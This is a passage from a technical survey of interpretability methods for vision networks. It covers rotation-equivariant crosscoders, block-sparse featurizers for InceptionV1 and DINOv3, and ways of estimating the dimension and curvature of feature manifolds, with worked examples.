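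Gorton calculated the similarity between every pair of blocks within each of three latents of decreasing curvature, which gives more specific evidence. For a curve latent, the rotation blocks match again only after a full turn. For a line latent, each block also matches the one eight places further on, a rotation of 180 degrees. A line's manifold can therefore contain only even harmonics, because odd harmonics change sign after half a turn.

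Reflections could separate features that rotations alone do not. The mirror image of a symmetrical arc is the same arc at another angle, so each of the arc's reflection blocks should match a rotation block. The reflection blocks of an S-shape have no such match, because no rotation within the image turns an S-shape into its mirror image.

### Limits of the method

The decoder has 32 blocks for every latent whether or not the network represents that feature equivariantly, so only the relationships between blocks are evidence about the network. The evidence for the clusters is a two-dimensional UMAP plot, and the gaps in it may be distortions. The paper covers one layer of one network. It does not report the reconstruction error, the number of latents or a numerical score for the match with known families.

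The 22.5-degree steps are less of a problem for curves. Sixteen evenly spaced points can determine the first seven harmonics if the higher ones are negligible. Given the shares that Fel and colleagues measured for the first three harmonics, two otherwise identical curve latents half a step apart would still have a best-match similarity of about 0.9. Finer steps would quickly increase the number of blocks, and one-degree steps would need 720, including reflections.

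The need to know the transformation in advance is harder to avoid. Gorton suggests scaling and hue rotation as further possibilities. Hue is cyclic and easy to change, but scaled copies of a feature often occur in different layers, so a crosscoder for a single layer would miss many of them. No simple image operation changes snout length. Fel and colleagues' dictionary of subspaces found the whole curve loop without needing rotated images during training.

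### A single matrix for each transformation

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, address the number of parameters the blocks need. They train an SAE whose latents are meant to stay the same when the image rotates, and separately fit a matrix that predicts how the activations change. Applying this matrix repeatedly gives repeated rotations, so the number of parameters does not grow with the number of steps. Their image experiments used 90-degree rotations, with and without flips.

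They also reimplemented the group crosscoder and compared it with their method on 16-dimensional artificial data. Their SAEs recovered the known features better, especially when there were many, but reconstructed the data less well. The test favoured their method, because a single matrix transformed every feature exactly as the method assumes.

On real activations, the fitted matrices gave high R² scores. In the three larger networks, however, leaving the activations unchanged already scored between 0.78 and 0.95. The last column below gives the share of the remaining variance that the matrix explained, calculated from the two scores:

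| Network and images | R² with no change | R² with fitted matrix | Remaining variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, simple shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| Galaxy model, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| Blood-cell model, single cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

A linear map therefore describes the effect of rotation almost perfectly in the small network, but misses much of it in the larger ones. None of these tests used InceptionV1.

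*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) also extends crosscoders, by giving each unit a subspace instead of a single direction. Such a unit could in principle represent a whole loop, though the work came from comparing vision models, not rotated images.

### Measuring equivariance without fitting a map

Other recent methods test whole layers, as Lenc and Vedaldi did, but without fitting a map for each transformation. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) compares the spatial patterns in a layer before and after small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. In a ResNet-18 classifier, the equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and 0.45 in the deeper ones. Training on transformed images raised the score in the deeper layers to 0.62 and increased invariance.

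Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) found in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* that SEIS wrongly counts a change as lost information when a rotation alters which channels are active as well as where they are active. This kind of change occurs when a curve rotates and activity passes from one curve neuron to another.

Their alternative uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among images before and after the transformation. Rotating activation space, including by reordering neurons, leaves this pattern unchanged. A score below 1 therefore rules out exact equivariance of this kind, but a score of 1 does not prove it. Training on transformed data raised the score in the last layer for most of their tasks, but not for colouring images.

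Schlesinger and colleagues also point out that only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees map a square pixel grid onto itself. Other angles require interpolation, which blurs the image slightly, though this barely affects CKA scores. Twelve of Gorton's 16 rotations require interpolation, so some differences between blocks may come from it.

### Symmetry in convolutional weights

If a layer contains rotated copies of its features, its weights should show some symmetry too. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, averaged all the kernels, or small grids of weights, in each layer. They scaled this mean kernel to length 1 and measured how far each of the seven non-trivial rotations and reflections of a square moved it:

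S = 1 − ½ · (average distance between the kernel and its transformed copies).

A perfectly symmetric kernel scores 1. In VGG-16 and Inception-V3, both trained on ImageNet, the first layer was less symmetric than the later ones. An untrained VGG-16 lacked this symmetry, and one trained to count heads largely lacked it too. In ResNet-18, symmetry dropped sharply at layers that skip every other position, which Alsallakh and colleagues attribute to uneven padding at the image's edges. In a related segmentation network, a different padding method made the weights more symmetric and raised the agreement between results for original and flipped images from 91.4% to 93.6%.

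Rotated copies would make the mean kernel symmetric, but so would unrelated kernels whose directions cancel out. Individual kernels need not be symmetric in either case. Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025), in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, found that a uniform component and two directional gradients together made up 79% of the kernels' squared weights in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet50. When they kept only these three components and retrained them, both networks recovered more than 92% of their original accuracy. Since a symmetric mean is compatible with both rotated and unrelated kernels, detecting families of rotated neurons requires comparing individual neurons' weights at matching relative orientations.

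## Dictionaries whose units are subspaces

A dictionary of subspaces can represent a whole loop in one unit, and unlike a group crosscoder, it doesn't require the researcher to know in advance which transformation moves along the loop. Each unit, called a block, is a set of *b* directions that switch on and off together, and an active block can contribute any point in the subspace its directions span. In June 2026, Fel and colleagues introduced three such dictionaries, which they call block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), and used them to re-examine the curve detectors of InceptionV1.

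*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each SAE design assumes features have a certain shape and tends to find only features of that shape. On this view, a dictionary is a hypothesis about how a network composes its activations. Dictionaries whose units are subspaces start from this argument.

### Why the additive model leads to a penalty on blocks

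Fel and colleagues start from the additive mixture of manifolds and assume that each manifold lies in a subspace of the same small dimension, *b*. Let the columns of D_g be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace of manifold *g*, and let z_g hold the *b* coordinates of a point in it. With Gaussian noise ε of variance σ² in each dimension,

x = Σ_g D_g z_g + ε,

and z_g is zero when manifold *g* is absent.

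Now suppose that each block is off with probability 1 − π and on with probability π, and that the coordinates of an active block are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of radius R and volume V. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior. The most probable coordinates, given *x*, follow in three steps:

1. An inactive block adds log(1 − π) to the log-probability, and an active one adds log π − log V. Switching a block on therefore costs log((1 − π)V/π), wherever in the ball the point lies.
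2. The Gaussian noise adds −‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² / (2σ²).
3. Reversing the signs and multiplying by σ² gives the quantity to minimize:

½‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² log((1 − π)V/π).

Once a block is active, the penalty doesn't depend on how many of its coordinates are nonzero. In an SAE that limits the number of active latents, each direction counts separately toward the limit, which favors tiling.

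The derivation assumes that the dictionary is known and the blocks are independent. The exact value of λ has little meaning, because V depends on the units of the coordinates. The prior also ignores curvature. It makes every point in the ball equally likely, so it treats a loop and a filled disc in the same plane as the same feature. A BSF therefore fits subspaces, and the researcher has to find the manifold by examining the points inside a subspace.

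### Three ways to select blocks

Finding the exact minimum is intractable for a large dictionary, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations. All of them reconstruct *x* as Σ D_g z_g and train on the squared error. In the formulas, Π_k keeps the *k* blocks with the longest coordinate vectors and sets the others to zero:

| Variant | Coordinates | What makes the code sparse |
|---|---|---|
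| Vanilla | z = Π_k(Wx + c) | a fixed number of active blocks |
| Grassmannian | z = Π_k(γDᵀx) | a fixed number of active blocks |
| Group lasso | z = sh(Wx + c) | a threshold for each block and a penalty λ Σ‖z_g‖ |

The vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately. It limits the size of each block's directions, because blocks could otherwise grow or shrink and distort the selection of blocks. The Grassmannian BSF uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, with one learned number γ to correct the scale. The directions within each block must be perpendicular to each other. They drift away from this slowly during training, so restoring them every 20 steps is enough.

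The group lasso shortens every block's coordinate vector by a learned threshold θ_g:

sh(z_g) = max(1 − θ_g/‖z_g‖, 0) · z_g.

For example, a threshold of 1 shrinks a block's coordinates from (3, 4), which has length 5, to (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4. A threshold of 6 sets both coordinates to 0.

None of the variants uses a ReLU, which would prevent the coordinates from being negative. With that restriction, a block with two perpendicular directions would cover only a quarter of its plane, one with 16 would cover 1/65,536 of its subspace, and neither could represent a loop around zero. Selecting blocks by the length of their coordinate vectors makes the selection independent of the axes, since rotating the axes inside a block changes its coordinates but not that length.

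### Reading a block

An SAE latent has one activation, whereas an active block has both a length, that of z_g, which indicates how strongly the feature is present, and a contribution, D_g z_g, which indicates where on the manifold the input lies. Because a block's axes are arbitrary, Fel and colleagues apply principal component analysis to its contributions over many inputs, then colour each part of an image by the first three resulting coordinates.

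In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun take most of their examples from DINOv3, a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabelled images. DINOv3 divides an image into patches and computes an activation vector for each. One block represents arches, and its coordinates change gradually from the foot of an arch to its top, in viaducts as well as churches. Another covers hands holding objects, from the wrist to the fingertips. A third runs from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets, and images optimized for points along that range change gradually from cabbage to cauliflower.

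Fel and colleagues compare the first reading to complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge at a given orientation anywhere within a small area. Models of these cells combine several filters and discard the exact position, while a BSF also keeps the position. But the two readings overlap if some parts of a manifold are farther from zero than others, because length then depends on position as well as presence.

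### A test with known manifolds

To test whether BSFs recover known manifolds, Fel and colleagues generated data by summing four features at a time from a set of 128. Half of the features were line segments, and the rest came from the seven other shapes in Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic test. Together, the 128 features needed about 237 dimensions, but the space had only 128, so the features were in superposition. The data had no noise, and every feature had the same average size.

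The researchers matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the feature's contribution that block alone reconstructed. For the SAE, they allowed as many latents as the feature had embedding dimensions. Its latents could also be negative, so the lack of a ReLU doesn't explain the difference between the methods:

| Method | R² per feature | R² after modification |
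|---|---|---|
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 0.99 | – |
| Three BSFs | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| SAE | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

This is good evidence that a single pass through a trained encoder can separate superposed manifolds. The data follow the additive model exactly, so the result doesn't show that real activations do. The best vanilla BSF had four-dimensional blocks and four active blocks per input, which matches the true number of active features, but nobody knows that number in advance for a real network. The test also requires a small, fixed group of directions to reconstruct each feature, so an SAE that tiled a manifold accurately would still score poorly.

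### Mixtures and sums

SMixAE and mixtures of factor analysers, both from work on language models, also have units with several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied subspaces theoretically for language models at about the same time as the BSF paper.

SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026, consists of many small autoencoders called experts, each with a narrow bottleneck. It passes the input through a modified ReLU and activates the experts with the largest bottleneck values. Fel and colleagues removed the modified ReLU and selected experts separately for each input instead of across a batch, which raised the score from 0.71 to 0.85. They report the two changes together, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

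A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) divides activation space into regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained versions with up to 32,000 regions on the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each region *k* has a centre μ_k and ten directions of local variation, which form the matrix W_k:

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε.

An MFA computes the probability that each region produced a given activation vector, then reconstructs the vector as an average of the regions' own reconstructions, weighted by these probabilities. Some regions cover a single word, such as "National" in different contexts, while others cover a theme such as films. Several neighbouring regions together cover a broad concept such as emotions, so an MFA also tiles such concepts, using flat patches instead of single directions.

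The weights have to add up to 1, which is a problem when an activation vector is the sum of several features. Suppose one region reconstructs a point *p* on a curve manifold and another reconstructs a point *q* on a colour manifold. If the activation vector is *p* + *q*, equal weights give only ½*p* + ½*q*. A separate region for every combination would solve this, but there are more than 10 million ways to choose four features from a set of 128.

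Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces the MFA had learned and fitted several of them jointly to each input, which raised the score to 0.88. The subspaces were therefore mostly usable, and the averaging had caused much of the loss. Fel and colleagues call this fix a heuristic because it abandons the MFA's probabilistic model.

The low score on synthetic sums is weak evidence about how useful MFAs are in language models. In most of the settings Shafran and colleagues tested, moving activations towards a region's centre controlled the model's output better than using SAE latents did. MFAs were also better than large SAEs at locating the representations that influence a model's answers.

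### Description length in DINOv3

Real activations have no known manifolds to check a dictionary against, so Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries by how briefly each could describe the activations. To find out how accurate a description has to be, they first rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and gave them to simple classifiers trained on the originals. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until R² fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

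They then trained 96 versions of each BSF on the network's last layer, with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks of up to 32 dimensions. Reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so R² alone would always favour the largest dictionary. The description length instead adds up the bits needed for four things:

- which *k* of the G blocks are active, at a cost of log₂ of the number of possible choices
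- the coordinates of the active blocks
- the part of the activation vector that the blocks leave unexplained
- the dictionary itself, shared among all the activation vectors

Encoding a coordinate takes roughly ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, where σ² is its variance and δ is the tolerated error. Specifying which 8 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 81 bits. If the blocks have three dimensions, an SAE with the same directions would need about 247 bits to specify which 24 of its 12,288 latents are active.

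With a tolerated error of 20%, the Grassmannian BSF needed fewer bits than an SAE at every dictionary size and every number of active blocks. The best block dimension was between two and four for the Grassmannian BSF and between one and three for the vanilla BSF, where a one-dimensional block is an SAE latent. Fel and colleagues consider the direction of the effect more reliable than the exact optimum, because description length changes little near its minimum.

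However, these comparisons hold the number of blocks constant. At *b* = 3, the dictionary has three times as many directions as the SAE, but naming the active units takes the same amount of information for both. The measured savings must therefore come mainly from better reconstruction. A comparison with equal numbers of directions would test the argument about naming more directly. Fel and colleagues also found that blocks improved reconstruction less in larger dictionaries, where several small units can cover the same feature.

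Two further comparisons favoured blocks. A single block usually identified an ImageNet class better than a single SAE latent, though the researchers fitted a direction within each block to identify the class, whereas an SAE latent's direction is fixed. Blocks also gave smoother activation maps across the image. With 64 active units per patch, maps from four-dimensional blocks were about five times as smooth as those from an SAE.

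### How many dimensions the blocks use

A block may leave some of its dimensions nearly unused. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank of each block's coordinates, which is 1 if the coordinates vary along a single direction and *b* if they vary equally along all *b* dimensions. The average settled between two and four, even for blocks with 16 dimensions. They conclude that DINOv3's features have about three dimensions on average.

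That conclusion depends on the measure. Stable rank compares the total variation with the variation along the strongest direction, so it gives weak directions little weight. Applied to the covariance matrix of the InceptionV1 curve block, it would be about 2.3, although the first three harmonics alone span six dimensions. (Applied to the coordinates themselves, it would be about 3.4.)

An appendix to the paper also reports the effective rank, which is computed from the entropy of the variances and gives weak directions more weight. For vanilla and Grassmannian blocks with 16 dimensions, the effective rank was about ten, or roughly 60% to 66% of the available dimensions. "Two to four" is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many strong directions a typical block has, but not of how many dimensions its manifold spans or of the manifold's intrinsic dimension, which is 1 for a curve's orientation.

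### The curve block of InceptionV1

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks on InceptionV1, then gave the network images of drawn curves at every orientation. One block was active at all orientations, whereas each curve neuron or SAE latent responded only to a limited range. They interpret these separate responses as fragments of one manifold. The test supports this interpretation for orientation, but because it used only curves, it can't show whether the block also responds to other things.

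The block's contribution m(θ) forms a closed loop, which they separated into harmonics. A sum of enough harmonics can describe any periodic response, including noise, so they worried that the harmonics might be an artefact. As a null test, they kept the first harmonic of the network's response and replaced the rest with random noise of the same total strength. They then passed this artificial response through the same block and repeated the analysis.

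The table shows each harmonic's share of the variance. The last column gives the shares for the idealized family of ten neurons that illustrated the handover between curve detectors:

| Harmonic | Network's response | Curve block | Null test | Ten idealized neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% | 45% |
| 2nd | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% | 31% |
| 3rd | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% | 16% |
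| 4th | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% | 6% |

The second and third harmonics in the block were 470 and 314 times as strong as in the null test. Because the block stayed active at every orientation, its contribution was a linear function of its input and couldn't create new harmonics. The harmonics therefore come from the network.

Passing this null test doesn't establish that they are anything more than a consequence of ordinary tuning. The noise took unrelated values at 1,800 orientations only 0.2 degrees apart, so its variance spread over hundreds of harmonics. A network's response changes gradually as a curve turns, which concentrates the variance in the first few harmonics. Almost any smooth loop other than a flat circle would therefore have passed by a wide margin.

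Bell-shaped tuning is a more demanding comparison, and it nearly explains the result. Without any fitting, the shares for the ten idealized neurons differ from those in the network's response by at most about five percentage points. Irregular spacing or differences between neurons could plausibly account for the rest. A test with the neurons' measured tuning curves would show how much, if anything, remains unexplained.

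The block itself fits the idealized neurons less well. Relative to the first harmonic, the second and third harmonics have only about half as much variance in the block as in the network's response. Other blocks may account for part of the response, in which case this block doesn't contain the whole manifold. The block doesn't lack dimensions, since its sixteen are enough for eight complete harmonics.

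### Neurons that repeat every 180 degrees

Some families of neurons in InceptionV1 have tuning that repeats after half a turn. Fel and colleagues write that these neurons read from the second harmonic of the curve manifold. Fel, Kowal and Byun repeat this in their post and also describe the harmonics as symmetries that the model has learned.

Part of the claim is true by definition. Such tuning has only even harmonics, so a neuron that computes it from the loop by a weighted sum has to use the second harmonic, the fourth or a higher even one.

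But the same tuning can arise without the curve manifold. For example, the response of a line detector that combines edge detectors from an earlier layer would also repeat every 180 degrees. Showing that a neuron reads the second harmonic would require tracing its input weights to that plane, or removing the plane and checking whether the neuron's response changes. Fel and colleagues report neither test, so their explanation remains a reasonable hypothesis suggested by the harmonic analysis.

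### Lighting and shadow in DINOv3

Curve orientation was a known property, so Fel and colleagues also looked for a manifold that nobody had described. They rendered twelve three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, under a simulated sun that moved around and above them. They ranked the blocks of a BSF trained on DINOv3 by how closely each block's contribution varied with the lighting across all twelve objects.

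One block followed luminance, the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another followed the volume of cast shadow. Both were active for every object, so neither simply detected a particular shape. The length of the luminance block's coordinate vector rose and fell with the true luminance as the sun circled the object, at each elevation from 15 to 90 degrees. The block's coordinates also ordered the patches of an image by how brightly they were lit.

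Fel and colleagues show matching curves and coloured images but give no correlation coefficient. They also chose the blocks by their scores on these renderings, and among thousands of blocks, some may follow a few smooth lighting curves by chance. Agreement across twelve objects makes this less likely, but a test on new objects is still needed. The block might also respond to the brightness of the image rather than to illumination. Testing it on a pale object in dim light and a dark one in strong light would help to separate the two.

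Luminance is also a weak example of a property that needs several dimensions, because the block encodes it mostly by length, which a single direction could also do. Fel and colleagues say an SAE would split lighting across many latents, but they show no SAE results for the renderings.

SAE latents can respond to shadows. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 32,000 latents to study DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Among the latents most useful for estimating depth, they found a group that responded to cast shadows and soft lighting gradients.

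### Where blocks may not fit

Fel and colleagues derive the penalty on blocks only for data that follow the additive model, which is still a hypothesis. They suspect blocks would suit language and video poorly, where features may be hierarchical or unfold over time. Fel, Kowal and Byun give robot models as another example, because the activations of these models follow a path through time.

The model card *bsf_070926* describes the one informal trial on a language model, a vanilla BSF trained on one layer of Qwen3-8B with 4,096 blocks of 64 dimensions and 16 active blocks per token. It explained 86.5% of the variance, but only 362 blocks were ever active, and about eight that were always on carried roughly half of the total strength. Blocks may suit language poorly, but the settings could also explain this result, since 16 active blocks provide 1,024 coordinates for each activation vector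 of 4,096 numbers, which is hardly sparse.

### Convex regions instead of curved manifolds

*Into the Rabbit Hull* also proposes a different geometry, in which a feature is a filled region between landmarks. The landmarks might be typical representations of a rabbit and of other animals, and a patch is represented by a weighted average of them. If a_ij is landmark *j* of region *i*, then

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ w_ij a_ij,

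where the first sum runs over the few active regions, no weight is negative and the weights within each region add up to 1. Three landmarks give a filled triangle. Such a region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The curve manifold is not convex, because a straight line between two opposite orientations passes through the empty middle of the loop.

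Both accounts add up contributions from a few features and differ only in the shape of each contribution. Fel, Wang and colleagues base theirs partly on attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different patches. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. For any one image, this gives a sum of convex regions. But the vectors change from image to image, so the argument doesn't establish a fixed set of landmarks.

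They report three preliminary tests on DINOv2:

- **Paths between patches:** straight lines between activation vectors left the area where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it.
- **Reconstruction:** averages of about ten landmarks per image reconstructed activations as well as the SAE or better.
- **Groups of landmarks:** the weights formed blocks of landmarks that were active together.

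Curved manifolds would explain the first result equally well. The result fits somewhat awkwardly with convex regions, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex and should contain those straight lines. Fel, Wang and colleagues interpret the bent paths as routes along the faces of the regions. Changes in which regions are active could also explain them. The second test compares landmarks for individual images with one dictionary for all images. The third result is also compatible with block sparsity.

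A clearer difference is what happens when someone pushes an activation towards a feature. With landmarks, the effect should reach a maximum at the landmark, and pushing further should move the activation away from realistic values. A single unbounded direction has no such maximum, but a closed loop is also bounded, so finding a maximum wouldn't by itself favour convex regions over manifolds. The two are even harder to tell apart when intensity varies, because a flat circle centred on zero then becomes a filled disc, which is convex.

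Fel, Wang and colleagues also prove that activations alone generally can't determine which convex regions produced a sum. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, but also the sum of three line segments. They suggest recording the output of each attention head separately. If different inputs activate different combinations of blocks, as in the synthetic test, a BSF can use those differences as well as the overall shape. If two features almost always occur together, it could still assign them to one block or split their sum incorrectly.

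## Measuring dimension, curvature and topology

After isolating one feature's contribution with a sweep of drawings or a dictionary block, researchers can measure the shape it traces. Several different measures are called dimension, and they can give different numbers for the same curve. Most measures also depend on how densely the points cover the manifold, how noisy the points are and how large each channel's values are.

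### A curve with exact answers

A simplified version of the InceptionV1 curve manifold has a known geometry. It keeps the three strongest harmonics of the curve block and treats each as a circle in its own plane:

m(θ) = (r₁ cos θ, r₁ sin θ, r₂ cos 2θ, r₂ sin 2θ, r₃ cos 3θ, r₃ sin 3θ)

A circle of radius r has variance r², so the measured shares of variance give r₁² = 0.59, r₂² = 0.18 and r₃² = 0.12. A plain circle with the same total variance, 0.89, has radius 0.94.

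A network produces the same activations every time it processes the same image, so a clean sweep contains no random noise. But textures, backgrounds and pixel rounding also shift the vectors. If these added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 1% of the loop's radius, to each of the 480 channels in mixed3b, the variation would add up over the channels, and two vectors for the same orientation would typically be 0.31 apart. Without it, vectors for orientations 5 degrees apart are separated by only 0.13.

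### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

In a small neighbourhood of a *d*-dimensional manifold, the number of points within a distance *r* grows as rᵈ. Two widely used estimators infer *d* from this growth. TwoNN takes the ratio μ of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour and its distance to the nearest. If the points are random and their density is locally constant, the fraction of ratios above *t* is t⁻ᵈ, and a line fitted to the logarithms gives *d*. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) uses *k* neighbours at distances T₁ to T_k:

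d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(T_k/Tᵢ) ]⁻¹, with the sum over i from 1 to k − 1,

and then averages over all points.

Both estimators assume random sampling, which a regular sweep violates. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) tested them on up to 200 evenly spaced points on a helix, a one-dimensional curve. TwoNN's estimate diverged to infinity, because each point on an evenly spaced curve has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so μ is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The MLE did not recover the correct dimension either. With ten neighbours, its formula gives about 1.4 even for evenly spaced points on a straight line. Drawing the orientations at random avoids this problem.

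Mordacq and colleagues instead estimate the dimension *d* from the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. For *n* points, this length grows as *n* to the power (*d* − 1)/*d*, so on a curve, where *d* is 1, it soon stops growing. On the example curve, the tree's length is 9.38 for 36 evenly spaced orientations and 9.56 for 72, which gives an estimate of 1.03 for *d*.

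Noise can cause larger errors. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested estimators on 500 noisy points from spheres of known dimension in a 32-dimensional space. TwoNN gave an estimate of 18.7 when the true dimension was 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 in each dimension, so on a circle of radius 1 it would separate two points by about 0.4, roughly 30 times the average spacing along the circle. The nearest neighbours therefore depended mostly on the noise, which fills all 32 dimensions. The estimators' average error exceeded the 50% limit the study had set, so the study drew no conclusions from its own dimension estimates.

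One remedy is to use more distant neighbours. The Gride estimator does this with ratios such as the distance from a point to its fourth-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its second, then moves to larger neighbourhoods. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses Gride to track how the estimated dimension changes with scale, because local estimates are typically too high when neighbourhoods are about as large as the noise. A value that stays constant over a range of larger scales is more credible than one from the two nearest neighbours.

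Neighbourhoods can also be too large. Local principal component analysis (PCA) counts the directions in which a neighbourhood varies appreciably, often those with more than 5% of the strongest direction's variance. On the example curve, sampled in steps of 5 degrees, six neighbours give a dimension of 1, but eight give 2 because the curve's bend then counts as a second direction. Applied to the whole loop, the same rule gives 6. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) reports that several estimators stabilised at 20 to 50 neighbours on a five-dimensional sphere with 1,000 points. The example curve would have to be sampled at several hundred orientations for 20 neighbours to cover a short enough stretch.

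For high-dimensional manifolds, the error usually goes the other way. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that TwoNN and the MLE underestimate high dimensions by a margin that grows with the true value. It also proves that the usual network layers cannot increase intrinsic dimension, although published estimates often rise in early layers. The theorem concerns infinitely small neighbourhoods, and a layer can still magnify variation that was previously too small to affect the estimate. A rising estimate may therefore reflect a real change in the geometry, but not a change in intrinsic dimension.

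### Participation ratio and stable rank

The number of linear dimensions a manifold spans is hard to count in real data, because noise gives every direction some variance. Researchers therefore use averages that depend on how evenly the variance is distributed. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, then

- participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²
- stable rank = Σ λᵢ / λ_max

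Both equal *k* if the variance is spread evenly over *k* dimensions. In the example, each circle divides its variance equally between two dimensions, so the six values are 0.295, 0.295, 0.09, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.06. The participation ratio is 0.89² / 0.197, or about 4.0, and the stable rank is 0.89 / 0.295, or about 3.0. (The full block's 3.4 includes the weaker harmonics.)

So the same curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, an embedding dimension of 6, a participation ratio of 4 and a stable rank of 3. Someone who mistook the participation ratio for the intrinsic dimension would look for four properties of the image, when the curve represents only orientation. If they mistook it for the embedding dimension and kept four principal components, they would discard the third harmonic, which accounts for 45% of the squared distance between neighbouring orientations.

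A participation ratio also doesn't measure shape. A filled four-dimensional ball has the same value as this loop. If the activation vectors come from photographs, the ratio describes all active features together, so more varied photographs can raise it even if every feature manifold stays the same.

### Curvature along a sweep

The curvature of a curve is the inverse of the radius of the circle that fits it best at a point. For a curve that moves at constant speed as θ changes, it is

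κ = ‖m″‖ / ‖m′‖².

Differentiating the *n*th harmonic once multiplies its size by *n*, and differentiating it twice multiplies it by n². In the example,

- ‖m′‖² = 0.59 + 4 × 0.18 + 9 × 0.12 = 2.39
- ‖m″‖² = 0.59 + 16 × 0.18 + 81 × 0.12 = 13.19

so κ = 3.63 / 2.39 = 1.52. The plain circle has a curvature of 1.06. The third harmonic has only 0.12 of the 0.89 units of variance but contributes 74% of ‖m″‖², so curvature depends heavily on weak harmonics that PCA plots often omit.

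With a regular sweep, one can estimate the derivatives from differences between nearby points. For a step *h*,

m′(θ) ≈ (m(θ + h) − m(θ − h)) / 2h
m″(θ) ≈ (m(θ + h) − 2m(θ) + m(θ − h)) / h².

The error is proportional to the square of the step size. In the example, the estimated curvature is 1.58 with 10-degree steps and 1.53 with 5-degree steps.

Smaller steps help only without noise, because the second formula divides any noise by h². With the noise described above and steps of 5 degrees, the error in m″ would have length about 70, while the true m″ has length 3.6. Fitting the first three harmonics to all 72 points and differentiating the fitted curve would reduce the error to about 0.36. This works well if higher harmonics are negligible, but otherwise the fit removes some of the real curvature along with the noise.

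*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) computes a related measure of curvature from the differences between successive video frames' representations, and reports its change relative to the raw pixels. In such studies, curvature usually means the angle between consecutive difference vectors, which depends on the spacing of the frames. On the example curve, the angle is about 12 degrees for steps of 5 degrees and 23 degrees for steps of 10, so a comparison needs equal steps or has to divide the angle by the distance between points.

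### Curvature from a cloud of points

When the order of the points is unknown, one can fit a curved surface to each neighbourhood. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Bias Formation in Deep Neural Networks*, use PCA to find the directions along the manifold and one direction perpendicular to it, then fit the perpendicular distance by a quadratic function. For a curve, if *o* is a neighbour's position along the tangent and *t* its distance from the tangent, the best fit is

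κ = 2 Σ o²t / Σ o⁴.

Ma and colleagues' closed-form solution omits the factor of 2. In the example, with the tangent known exactly, neighbours up to 10 degrees away on either side give a curvature of 1.57, and neighbours up to 20 degrees away give 1.72.

Surfaces can bend in several ways at once, so there are several kinds of curvature. Ma and colleagues compute Gaussian curvature by multiplying the curvatures in different directions, so a surface that bends in only one direction, such as a tube, scores zero. A surface in activation space also has many directions perpendicular to it, and a fit in only one of them can miss bending in the others. These limitations matter more for the object manifolds they measured than for a single curve.

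Scalar curvature, a common choice for manifolds of two or more dimensions, depends only on distances within the manifold. It is zero for every curve, however tightly wound, and for a sheet of paper rolled into a tube. A sphere of radius 1 and dimension *d* has a scalar curvature of d(d − 1). The value of 1.52 for the curve manifold therefore can't be compared with a published scalar curvature.

A manifold's dimension also doesn't determine its curvature. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) illustrates this with surfaces that bend equally in opposite directions, and compares linear dimension, intrinsic dimension and curvature in a ResNet-18 classifier to test whether they vary together.

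### Distance along the manifold and in a straight line

The length of a curve is the integral of its speed ‖m′‖. In the example, the curve manifold has a speed of √2.39 ≈ 1.55 at every orientation, so its length is 2π√2.39 ≈ 9.71. This is 1.64 times the length of the plain circle, which is 5.93.

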